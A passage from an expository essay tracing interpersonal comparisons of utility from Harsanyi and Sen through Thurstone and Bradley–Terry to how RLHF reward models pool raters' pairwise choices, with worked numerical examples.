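|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **0.6** |
| Person 2, with her numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Sum after doubling** | **1** | **1.2** |

With the original numbers, A has the larger sum. But person 2's numbers come from her choices between gambles, which do not determine a unit. If we double her numbers, they still describe every choice she makes, but B now has the larger sum.

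This does not contradict the theorem, because we can adjust the weights. Suppose society prefers A, and weights of 1 and 1 describe its preferences. If we double person 2's numbers, weights of 1 and ½ describe the same preferences. Until we have fixed the units, we cannot conclude from the first pair of weights that society treats the two people as equals, or from the second that it neglects person 2. A society that lets one nobleman's wishes outweigh those of a thousand servants also satisfies all three premises, if it is consistent about risk and never overrides a unanimous preference. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

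Adding a premise that everyone counts equally only helps once we know what equal counting is. We can give everyone a weight of 1, as we did twice in the table, and still get either answer. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, points out that such a premise is easy to add and that Harsanyi did not think it necessary.

According to Nebel, the philosopher John Broome takes the theorem's conclusion itself as the basis for comparing people's well-being. On this view, to judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another is also to judge that it is larger. Suppose person 1 gains from option A and person 2 gains from option B. If society's considered view is that A is better, then person 1's gain is larger, and we should choose units of well-being in which the plain sum is higher for A.

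This view fits how people often reason, since it is hard to separate how much a benefit matters from how big it is. But it means we cannot justify the weights by comparing benefits, because we derive the comparison from the weights. Robbins's believer in caste would give members of his own caste ten times the weight and infer that their benefits are ten times as large. To object to his weights, we would need some other way of comparing benefits.

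### Harsanyi's common unit

Harsanyi thought that facts about people could supply the unit. Mongin (1994) counts this as the third of Harsanyi's main arguments for utilitarianism, alongside the impartial observer and the aggregation theorem. In the dictionary entry, Harsanyi starts with someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To choose sensibly, that person must compare utility differences, as we do in most everyday comparisons.

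If everyone had the same tastes, the giver could just ask how much he himself would enjoy the concert. Because tastes differ, he has to imagine having each friend's tastes as well. Harsanyi expressed this as

u_i(x) = V(x_i, R_i),

where x_i is person i's situation in state x, and R_i lists everything about person i that explains their tastes, including genes, education and experience. The function V stands for the psychological laws that determine how much satisfaction someone with given characteristics gets from a given situation. Since R_i already includes everything that makes people differ, V is the same for everyone. Harsanyi called the assumption behind this the similarity postulate: once we allow for the differences we know about, other people's basic reactions are much like our own.

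Suppose a man came to love opera at forty. He remembers evenings at the opera from before and after, and judges that he now gets five times as much out of them. He can use these memories to compare two of his friends. If the same psychological laws apply to them, a friend who resembles his younger self would get about a fifth as much from an opera ticket as one who resembles him now.

In 1955 Harsanyi answered Jevons's worry that minds might differ in ways nobody could discover. He argued that it is unscientific to suppose a hidden difference between two people who behave alike in every observable way. This claim was bolder than Robbins's moral postulate that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, because Harsanyi presented his as the hypothesis any scientist should start from. On his account, someone who believes that caste affects satisfaction must give a psychological reason for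 thinking so.

The answer works best for people who are alike in everything we can observe, but we mostly need to compare people who are not. Suppose V gives the opera lover 5 for an evening at the opera and 0 for an evening at home. If we multiply all his utilities by ten, so that the opera gets 50 and home stays at 0, he makes the same choices. We can rescale each type of person's utilities separately, so even if everyone shares the same V, people's choices in their own lives do not determine how one type's utilities compare with another's. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choice behaviour alone cannot settle how people's strengths of preference compare. The man's memory of his younger self adds information that his choices do not, but we have to trust that he has not changed how he uses the scale.

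Broome raised another difficulty in 1993. Harsanyi needed people to have the same preferences between positions, such as being a monk with a monk's tastes or a trader with a trader's. It may well be a psychological law that a monk's upbringing leads people to prefer the monk's life, and a trader's upbringing the trader's. But a monk and a trader who both accept this law can still disagree about which life is better, because agreeing on what causes their preferences does not give them the same preferences. If impartial observers disagree in this way, each arrives at a weighted sum, but the weights differ between observers.

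Gandjour discusses how people attribute mental states to others and concludes from this that Harsanyi's model of an equal chance of being anyone does not enable us to compare strengths of preference. This is right if enabling us means giving us a procedure whose result we can check, which Harsanyi did not claim to have. He admitted that we know little about the true form of V and must expect significant errors, especially about people from cultures very different from our own. His hardest case was a group of people who say they take great pleasure in an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy. He thought there might be no way to decide whether their enjoyment was deep or they were deceiving themselves.

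But he insisted that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless, and that few moral and political decisions depend on cases as hard as this one. It is hard to believe, for example, that a healthy driver's convenience matters more to him than a clinic does to a woman who will die without it. Harsanyi's method justifies confidence in such a comparison, but it does not give the exact rate at which to trade one person's utility for another's. Adding utilities requires that rate whenever the gains are closer in size.

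### Whether gambles measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi would not have established utilitarianism even if we had a common unit. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's theorems are about numbers that we construct from choices between gambles. Arrow in 1951 and Rawls in 1971 had already objected that such numbers only reflect people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance.

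Suppose that welfare has a scale of its own and that each person's utility, as we measure it from their choices between gambles, is the square root of their welfare. Such people are cautious enough to prefer a welfare of 4 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 9, even though the gamble averages 4.5.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under A | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Welfare under B | 9 | 4 | 13 |
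| Utility under A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Utility under B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Total welfare is higher under A, but total utility is higher under B. Adding up the utilities in effect gives extra weight to the welfare of people who have little of it, which is a respectable moral view but not the utilitarian one.

Greaves quotes Sen's reply to anyone who insists on using von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities (V-values), which come from gambles: "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only". Harsanyi answered in 1977 that if we always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of V-values, we are behaving as utilitarians, and that refusing to call V-values welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had anticipated the exchange in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker complains that he cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to behaviour. The other replies that nobody can observe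 an impartial observer's choices between being different people either, so both sets of numbers come from introspection.

Greaves sides with Harsanyi, though for a different reason. She argues that before the 1940s words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing they said or thought settled whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to use gambles to make the word precise and then ask whether utilitarianism, understood this way, is true. On her account, he could not have confused utility with an independent measure of welfare, because no determinate measure existed.

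Her argument is persuasive about the word "utilitarianism". If society satisfies Harsanyi's premises with equal weights in these units, it prefers B in the example, whether we say it is adding utilities or adding the square roots of welfare. The dispute is then about what to call a ranking that everyone accepts. But someone who believes that welfare has its own scale can reject the premises instead. If 16 and 0 is really more welfare than 9 and 4, a utilitarian should choose A, even though a cautious observer who might turn out to be person 2 would choose B. To answer this critic, we have to ask whether welfare can be measured without gambles, perhaps by counting the smallest improvements a person can notice.

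### Which rescalings may not matter

Sen made his largest contribution to the question in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He asked what each kind of utility comparison between people would allow us to do, leaving aside how we might make the comparisons. He let rules take people's utility numbers as input instead of Arrow's rankings, so a rule could in principle use all the information in the numbers. He then required a rule to give society the same ranking for any two sets of numbers that differ only in ways we regard as arbitrary, such as the choice of a zero.

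We can therefore find out which rules are available by listing the rescalings that must leave society's ranking unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) set out the main cases in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. In the table, a and a_i are any positive numbers, and b and b_i are any numbers.

| | Rescalings that must not change society's ranking | What we can compare between people | Examples of rules permitted |
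|---|---|---|---|
| No comparability | a_i × u_i + b_i, different for each person (or, with ordinal utility, any change that preserves that person's order) | Nothing | Dictatorship, and nothing else that meets Arrow's other conditions |
| Level comparability | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Who is better off | Maximin; leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person |
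| Unit comparability | a × u_i + b_i, with the same a for everyone | Gains and losses | The sum, the average, weighted sums |
| Full comparability | a × u_i + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Gains, losses and levels | All the rules that level or unit comparability permits, and mixtures such as the average minus a small penalty for inequality |

The fewer comparisons we accept between people, the more rescalings of utility must leave a rule's choice unchanged. Suppose two people have utilities of 16 and 0 under option A, and 9 and 4 under option B, and that only their levels are comparable. We may then replace each utility with its square root, because this never changes who is better off than whom. Maximin picks B before and after. The sum picks A before and B after, so someone who can compare only levels cannot use it.

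Harsanyi pointed out in his dictionary entry that we cannot combine these assumptions freely. Anyone who compares gains between people must accept cardinal utility, because if two of my gains are each comparable with yours, they are comparable with each other. And anyone who accepts cardinal utility and compares levels must also compare gains. Suppose you and I start out equally well off, and we are equally well off again after our situations change. Our gains must then have been the same size, and I can measure all our other gains against them.

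Sen used his method to prove that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to make such measurements, but unless we also compare them between people, dictatorship is still the only rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives allows a rule to use only two numbers from each person when it ranks two options. When the third villager was healthy, she had utilities of 3 for the clinic and 2 for the car park. When she was ill, she had 100 and 2. If we multiply the first pair by 98 and subtract 194, we get the second pair, so a rule that ignores each person's unit and zero has to treat the two cases alike. We could tell them apart by comparing her gain from the clinic with her gain from some third option, but independence rules out using a third option,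 so cardinal utility is no more useful here than a ranking.

We could give up independence instead, for example by setting the utility of every person's best option to 1 and their worst to 0. But adding a new option that somebody hates would change how society ranks the old ones. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes using richer information about utility, including comparisons between people, as the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

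The comparisons do not have to be exact. Sen also studied cases in which we know only a range for how much one person's unit is worth relative to another's. In the table for persons 1 and 2, A gives person 1 a gain of 1, while B gives person 2 a gain of 0.6. If person 2's unit is worth k of person 1's, the sum favours A whenever k is below about 1.67. If we know that k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, we can recommend A. If we know only that it lies between 1 and 2, we cannot say which option is better. Sen's own example was Nero, who is said to have burned Rome for his pleasure. We can conclude that his gain was smaller than the other Romans' losses without knowing exactly how their units compare.

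### When only the sum is left

The Belgian economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, with unit comparability, a few further conditions leave adding utilities as the only possible rule. They assumed at least three options and a rule that produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever people's utilities are. The rule must also meet four conditions.

- The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, with utilities in place of rankings.
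- An option that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good for society, and it is better for society if it is also better for someone.
- If people exchange their utility functions, so that each has the numbers another had before, society's ranking stays the same. This condition is called anonymity.
- The ranking stays the same if we move each person's zero separately or change everyone's unit together.

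The only rule that satisfies all of these is to add up the utilities.

The first two conditions together imply that society can judge an option by its list of utilities alone. Suppose two people have utilities of 5 and 1 under A, and 2 and 4 under B, so that both lists add up to 6. By anonymity, we can write each list in ascending order, which gives 1 and 5 for A, and 2 and 4 for B. Moving a person's zero doesn't change how society ranks the options, so we can subtract 1 from the first number in both lists and 4 from the second. That leaves 0 and 1 for A, and 1 and 0 for B. In ascending order, both are 0 and 1, so society must be indifferent between A and B.

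The same steps, repeated often enough, make any two lists of utilities with the same total identical. If A's utilities were 5 and 2 instead, society would prefer A to B, because A would be better than an option with utilities 5 and 1, which ties with B. Society therefore always prefers the option with the larger total.

Anonymity makes the weights equal, which no condition in Harsanyi's theorem did. Equal weights have a definite meaning here because the utilities are already in a common unit. When a fixed total income is divided and each extra pound is worth less than the one before, the sum of utilities is greatest when any two people who differ only in name have equal incomes. This is close to Pigou's argument for transfers.

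When d'Aspremont and Gevers replaced unit comparability with level comparability, they derived leximin. They also had to assume that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking, and that the rule does not always favour the best-off. Leximin lets the worst-off person who has a preference decide the ranking, even if everyone else would lose a great deal.

A rule that may not use any information about who is worse off will ignore how utility is distributed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers say themselves that the condition of unit comparability builds this in. This doesn't show that we should add utilities if we can compare gains and protect the worst-off if we can compare levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers add that once we allow any comparisons between people, it would be natural to allow comparisons of both gains and levels. The sum then has rivals, such as leximin and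 the average minus a penalty for inequality, and anyone who prefers the sum needs a moral argument against them.

The theorem also assumes the common unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe the numbers in it as each person's utility "seen through the planner's eyes", so the planner must already have put everyone's gains on one scale. Harsanyi's observer does this by imagining other people's lives. Psychologists had been trying since 1927 to build scales from how often people choose one thing over another, which is easier to observe.

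## How choice frequencies became utilities, 1927 to 2022

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days does not always prefer the same one. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) used this inconsistency to define a unit of measurement.

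He supposed that how good a specimen seems varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever of the two seems better at the time. He spaced out the scale so that the impressions a specimen makes follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. The middle of the curve is the specimen's position on the scale, and the curve's standard deviation is the specimen's dispersion. If all specimens have the same dispersion, and we use it as the unit, A is 1.41 × x above B, where x is the number of standard deviations that matches the share of judgements in A's favour. The factor 1.41 (the square root of 2) appears because both impressions vary. A share of 84 per cent gives an x of 1 and 98 per cent gives an x of 2, so A is twice as far ahead of B at 98 per cent.

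Thurstone called his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and admitted that he had no idea what physical reality it might have, if any.

Thurstone's law at first applied to one observer who judged every pair many times. He extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, replacing the share of occasions on which one judge prefers A with the share of judges who prefer A. He called this an assumption, and thought it safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. Raters who disagree about whether a chatbot should open with survival rates are split in this way.

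Thurstone also saw that differences noticed equally often need not be equal, although educators had been building scales on the principle that they are. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he considered three specimens, A, B and C, that are progressively harder to judge. B's dispersion is one and a half times A's, and C's is one and a half times B's. If B lies one of A's dispersions above A, and C lies one of B's dispersions above B, then 71 per cent of judges prefer B to A and 71 per cent prefer C to B, even though the second distance is one and a half times the first. Thurstone concluded that the principle holds only if all the specimens are equally ambiguous, which he thought unlikely for things as varied as English compositions.

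### The logistic formula

In 1952 Bradley and Terry replaced Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, which has almost the same shape but is easier to calculate with. In their model, each option has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)). An option three times as strong as another therefore beats it three times out of four. A reward model's scores are the logarithms of such strengths.

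In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable uses of the method. In sport, nobody thinks that the gap between two teams' scores measures how much a victory is worth to anyone. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments for the Bradley–Terry formula and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of pairwise comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity. This simplicity is a good reason to use the model to predict results, but it does not support reading the scores as amounts of welfare.

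The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same when other options become available. (This axiom is also known as independence from irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns choice probabilities, unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns society's ranking.) The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later that the axiom fails when some options are similar. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the example of people who are as likely to choose a pony as a bicycle. If we offer them a second bicycle in another colour, Luce's axiom implies that a third of them will take the pony. We would expect half to still take the pony and the rest to divide between the bicycles.

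Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, made the formula a standard tool of economics in the 1970s. In his version, an option's utility is the sum of a part that depends on what the researcher has measured, such as fare and travel time, and a random part that covers everything else. Each person picks the option with the highest utility. If the random parts are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly Luce's.

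The random part need not represent mistakes. Thurstone's observer draws a new utility function on every occasion and then maximises it. McFadden pointed out that this is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, each of whom chooses once. Economists preferred the second reading because it treats everyone as rational. But if both readings fit the data, we cannot tell from a 73 per cent share for A whether everyone leans towards A, or 73 per cent are sure of A and 27 per cent are just as sure of B.

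McFadden tested his method on BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that about 15 per cent of trips to work would be by BART. His team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later admitted in Access Magazine that they had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown how much anyone cared about the train, because predicting how many people will take it requires only the odds that they will choose it.

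In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the formula to training from human feedback. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game, and fitted a reward function to their choices. They compared the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference in reward, and used the same error rate for everyone.

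Lambert and colleagues write that researchers then moved to language, first asking people to choose among four texts and later using pairs of summaries. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss.

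### What one rater's choices reveal

Suppose that rater 1 could compare A and B many times without remembering his earlier answers, and that he picks A 73 per cent of the time. Then

sigmoid(c_1 × (u_1(A) − u_1(B))) = 0.73.

The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the product of his consistency and his utility difference is 1. We cannot determine either factor from his choices.

| Choice consistency c_1 | Utility difference u_1(A) − u_1(B) | Share of choices for A |
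|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73 per cent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73 per cent |

The man in the last row cares four times as much as the man in the second row, but he is so much less reliable that the two men choose alike.

Adding responses does not separate the scale of a rater's utilities from his consistency. Suppose rater 1 also picks A over a third response, D, 95 per cent of the time. The product of his consistency and the utility difference is then about 3, compared with 1 for A and B. If he is equally consistent in both comparisons, his utility difference between A and D is three times that between A and B. This measures his utility cardinally, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did with gambles, but we can still double all his utilities and halve his consistency without changing any prediction. The factor of three also depends on the logistic curve, since the same choices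 give a factor of about 2.7 on Thurstone's normal curve.

Thurstone had more information when he estimated how much the dispersions of his specimens differed. Every judgement mixes the dispersions of two specimens, as he noted in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, but each specimen appears in several pairs. Four specimens make six pairs, which give six equations. If one specimen supplies the zero and the unit, there are also six unknowns, namely the position and dispersion of each of the other three. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) gives a criterion for deciding whether to treat the dispersions in a set of data as equal.

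We cannot do the same for raters. Each choice depends on only one rater's utilities, so no equation relates rater 1's unit to rater 2's, however many labels we collect.

### Why economists do not compare coefficients across groups

Choice economists call this the confounding of scale with error variance. Choices become less consistent as the spread of the random part of utility grows. If we double both the measured part and the spread, nobody's choices change. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, explains that estimated coefficients show the effect of each variable relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. Analysts usually set the scale to 1. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, does the same but warns that the scale still exists even though we cannot identify it.

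The convention is harmless within a single group, but it can mislead anyone who compares two. Suppose a model of commuting gives each minute of travel time a coefficient of −0.06 in one city and −0.03 in another. Commuters in the first city may dislike each minute of travel twice as much, or they may dislike it equally while factors the survey missed, such as crowding, vary half as much there. William Greene warns in his slides for NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* that ignoring differences in scale distorts the coefficients, and he lets the error variance depend on people's age, sex and income.

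Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 how to estimate the ratio of two groups' scales, but only by assuming that the groups have the same tastes. Similarly, we could find out whether rater 1 is less consistent than rater 2 if we assumed that both care equally about, say, correct arithmetic, but that assumption is itself the kind of interpersonal comparison we are trying to make.

Economists can also divide the coefficient for a minute of travel by the coefficient for a pound of fare. The scale cancels out, leaving the value of a minute in pounds, which they can compare between the two cities. But adding up these values as welfare requires that a pound be worth the same to everyone, which was also the problem with Kaldor's compensation test.

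### One consistency for everyone

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows how easily an analysis of pooled reward models can assume that all raters are equally consistent. The paper derives choice probabilities from random noise with a spread of τ, which makes consistency equal to 1/τ, and then sets τ to 1 for every rater "for simplicity". Its results do not depend on this assumption because they concern the pooled win probability, not the utilities behind it.

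For one rater, setting consistency to 1 only chooses a unit of utility. That unit is the difference at which he picks the better response 73 per cent of the time. But if we set everyone's consistency to 1 and then add or average their utilities, we treat that difference as equally large for all of them. This assumption is called unit comparability, and the labels provide no evidence for it.

Suppose one rater picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and another picks B 95 per cent of the time. If both have a consistency of 1, the first gains 1 from A and the second gains 3 from B, so B has the higher total utility. If the first rater's consistency is only 0.2 because he labels late at night, the same 73 per cent implies that he gains 5 from A, so A has the higher total.

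Assuming that all raters choose equally consistently has the same mathematical effect as Robbins's postulate that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, but developers adopt the assumption for convenience rather than on moral grounds. Lambert and colleagues include the idea that RLHF extracts people's preferences uniformly in their list of its unstated presumptions. Equal consistency would also be an odd moral postulate, since a rater who gets tired, and whose choices become less consistent, would count for less.

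Many things change a rater's consistency without changing what is at stake. A doctor who compares two answers about chemotherapy might notice a wrong dose 95 per cent of the time, and a patient only 60 per cent of the time, though the patient has far more to lose from it. If a model assumes that both are equally consistent, the doctor's estimated utility difference is about seven times as large as the patient's. Raters also become less consistent when they skim long responses in a hurry or when their attention fades over a day of labelling. Choices are more consistent when the interface highlights how two responses differ than when it hides the second response below the first. McFadden found something similar among travellers, who are more sensitive to parking charges than to their cars' depreciation, although they pay for both.

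*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single fixed consistency factor with one that varies across training examples, and estimates the factor's distribution along with the language model. This improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small model. The result suggests that allowing for variation is useful, but it does not show what the variation means. Imai and colleagues call the factor preference strength, but also say that fixing it treats all choices as equally confident, consistent or decisive. A method that gives decisive choices more influence will favour careful raters as well as those with strong preferences.

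### The spelling error

One person can also choose more consistently in some cases than in others, and may be nearly certain about a trivial choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two cases. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People pick the better response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

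A choice can be nearly certain just because the options are alike in every other respect. If one of two otherwise identical bicycles came with a free bell, nearly everyone would choose that one, including people who would much rather have a pony, because the bell is the only difference between the bicycles. Similarly, nothing in the misspelt response makes up for its error.

Two shares close to 100 per cent can still be far apart on the scale. A share of 99 per cent corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a share of 99.99 per cent to a gap of 9.2. But telling these apart would take hundreds of labels on the same pair, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically have only one label per pair. There is also no reason to expect the medical case to have the higher share, since many readers would spot a misspelt word sooner than a wrong dose.

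A defender of the formula could instead define utility as whatever governs the choices. The two gaps are then equal because people choose equally reliably. This definition is consistent, but a defender who adopts it can no longer claim that the gaps measure how much better a person finds one response than another.

Whitfill and Slocum's objection applies even before pooling, because they model a single developer who has to trade an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another, rather than disagreement between people. If choice frequencies do not measure one person's utility differences in a constant unit, giving everyone the same consistency cannot produce a common unit.

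### Human comparisons in recent training

Developers now have several alternatives to human comparisons. In its 2025 report on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it used rules to check answers to mathematics and coding problems, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on pairs judged by another of its language models. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own open-ended responses against written rubrics. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it trained Claude with both human and AI feedback. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and said that Claude uses it to rank possible responses for training.

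These methods still require someone to decide how much each consideration counts. Someone who writes a rubric can at least write that decision down so that others can dispute it. A language model used as the judge may have learned its standards partly from pooled human comparisons, in which case it may reproduce their weighting.

Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) describes rule-based checks and comparisons with reference answers. It also describes a reward model, trained on human preference data, for questions without a reference answer. Raters are most likely to want different things on these questions.

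## What pooling does to preference strength, as worked out from 2023

Even if all raters were equally consistent and their utilities had a common unit, a pooled reward model would not add them up. Its training loss uses choice probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 however strongly a rater feels. In 2023 researchers began to study how this affects people who disagree. Much of what they found follows from the choice formula and some arithmetic.

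### Two responses

Write d_i for u_i(A) − u_i(B), the amount by which rater i prefers A to B. It is negative if the rater prefers B. Write s_i for the share of the labels that rater i supplies. With many labels, the share that favours A is

p = s_1 × sigmoid(c_1 × d_1) + … + s_n × sigmoid(c_n × d_n).

If the two scores can take any value, the best-fitting score gap is the log-odds of this share:

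r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose three raters each supply a third of the labels and all have a consistency of 1. The first two prefer A by 0.5 and the third prefers B by 3. They pick A 62, 62 and 5 per cent of the time, so A gets 43 per cent of the labels and the score gap is −0.28. B scores higher and also has the higher average utility. The table shows what happens if we change one thing at a time.

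| | Average of the three utility differences | Share of labels for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | −0.67 | 43 per cent | −0.28: B wins |
| Third rater's preference is ten times as strong | −9.67 | 41 per cent | −0.34: B wins |
| First two raters are four times as consistent | −0.67 | 60 per cent | +0.42: A wins |
| Third rater is a sixth as consistent | −0.67 | 54 per cent | +0.16: A wins |
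| Third rater supplies a fifth of the labels | −0.67 | 51 per cent | +0.03: A wins |

In the second row, the third rater has far more at stake, but she already picked B 95 per cent of the time, so her labels can hardly change. In the last three rows, nobody's preferences have changed. A wins because the first two raters concentrate better, because the third is tired, or because she works fewer hours than the others.

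We can now calculate the rate at which the pooled score trades one rater's gain against another's loss. Let q_i be the chance that rater i picks A. If d_i rises slightly, the score gap rises in proportion to

s_i × c_i × q_i × (1 − q_i).

In the original case, q_i × (1 − q_i) is 0.235 for each of the first two raters and 0.045 for the third. A small improvement for one of the first two therefore counts about five times as much as an equal improvement for the third. Such improvements count most for raters who are closest to indifference.

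If all the raters are close to indifference, the formula becomes much simpler. Near zero, sigmoid(x) is about ½ + x/4, and the log-odds of ½ + y are about 4y. The fours cancel, which leaves

r(A) − r(B) ≈ s_1 × c_1 × d_1 + … + s_n × c_n × d_n.

With equal shares, this is the average across raters of consistency times utility difference. If the third rater preferred B by only 0.6, for example, the score gap would be 0.13 under either formula. So for small differences, pooling adds up weighted utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But a rater's weight depends on their consistency and the number of labels they supply, and Harsanyi would not have accepted either as a reason to count someone for more.

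When all the raters have strong preferences, each probability is close to 0 or 1. The share p is then the share of labels from people who prefer A, so each comparison counts as one vote. If the first two raters also felt strongly, A would get two thirds of the labels and a score gap of 0.69, no matter how much the third rater stood to lose.

Most cases lie between these two extremes, and a strong minority preference can win some of them. When three equally consistent raters supply equal shares of the labels, one can outweigh the other two only if their preferences are fairly weak. If those two each prefer A by more than 1.1, each picks it more than 75 per cent of the time, so A gets over half the labels even if the third rater never picks it.

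*The Sign Estimator* describes the standard approach as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A by 1 and 30 per cent prefer B by 3, all with a consistency of 1. Average utility favours B by 0.2, but the score gap favours A by 0.10. If the minority prefers B by 300 instead, average utility favours B by 89.3 and the score gap still favours A, by 0.05.

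Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, trace the error to when the averaging happens. The loss averages the raters' choice probabilities, whereas a model of average utility would average their utilities first and then calculate a probability. A single rater with the average utility difference of −0.67 would pick A 34 per cent of the time, not 43. The two figures are approximately equal when the differences between raters are small. Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimisation, but note that their analysis also applies to reward models.

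### A cap on influence

Real reward models score features of responses rather than each response separately, so we also need to know what happens when raters care about different features. Suppose two responses can differ in brevity, warmth and so on, and each rater's preference between them is a weighted sum of these differences. Let v_i be the vector of rater i's weights, each multiplied by c_i, and let L_i be its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A large L_i means rater i's choices are decisive.

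If the feature differences are independent and follow standard normal distributions, the pooled model's own weights point in the same direction as the average over raters of

m(L_i) × v_i.

Here m(L_i) is the average of q × (1 − q) over all the comparisons, where q is the chance that the rater picks the first response. The model thus re-weights the raters, giving the largest multiplier to those who are often close to indifference.

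| Decisiveness L | Multiplier m(L) | Influence m(L) × L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

As raters become more decisive, the multiplier falls towards zero, but the vector it multiplies, v_i, gets longer about as fast as the multiplier shrinks. The product approaches a vector of fixed length, about 0.4, that points in the direction of the rater's tastes. The most decisive raters therefore have more influence than anyone else, but their influence is capped. The phrase "too little influence" in *The Sign Estimator* describes this correctly if the standard is average utility.

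Suppose one rater cares only about brevity, with a decisiveness of 1, and another cares only about warmth, with a decisiveness of 10. If they are equally consistent, the average of their utilities gives warmth ten times the weight of brevity, while the pooled model gives it 1.9 times the weight. If the second rater cared ten times more, the ratio in the average would rise to 100, but the pooled model's would still be 1.9.

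### The Borda order

With two responses, the score gap matches the labels exactly, but with more than two, an exact match is often impossible. In the voting example where majority rule picks no winner, each of three options beats the next by two votes to one, and the last beats the first by the same margin. To match these shares, each option's score would have to be 0.69 above the next one's, and the last option's score 0.69 above the first's. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses the same shares to show that no set of scores can do this, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The loss is lowest when all three options have the same score.

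In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which standard they apply and whatever makes them choose differently on different days. They proved that, whatever the hidden context, the loss produces scores that rank responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons each one wins. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that developers compare every pair of responses equally often, and that the scores can take any value.

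The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise we could reduce the loss by raising or lowering that response's score. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every other response, and that A wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A therefore has more predicted wins, and so more actual wins. The same reasoning shows that if every team in a football league plays every other equally often, with no draws, Bradley–Terry ratings put the teams in order of games won. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because the score of a response that always won would otherwise grow forever. The penalty does not change the order.)

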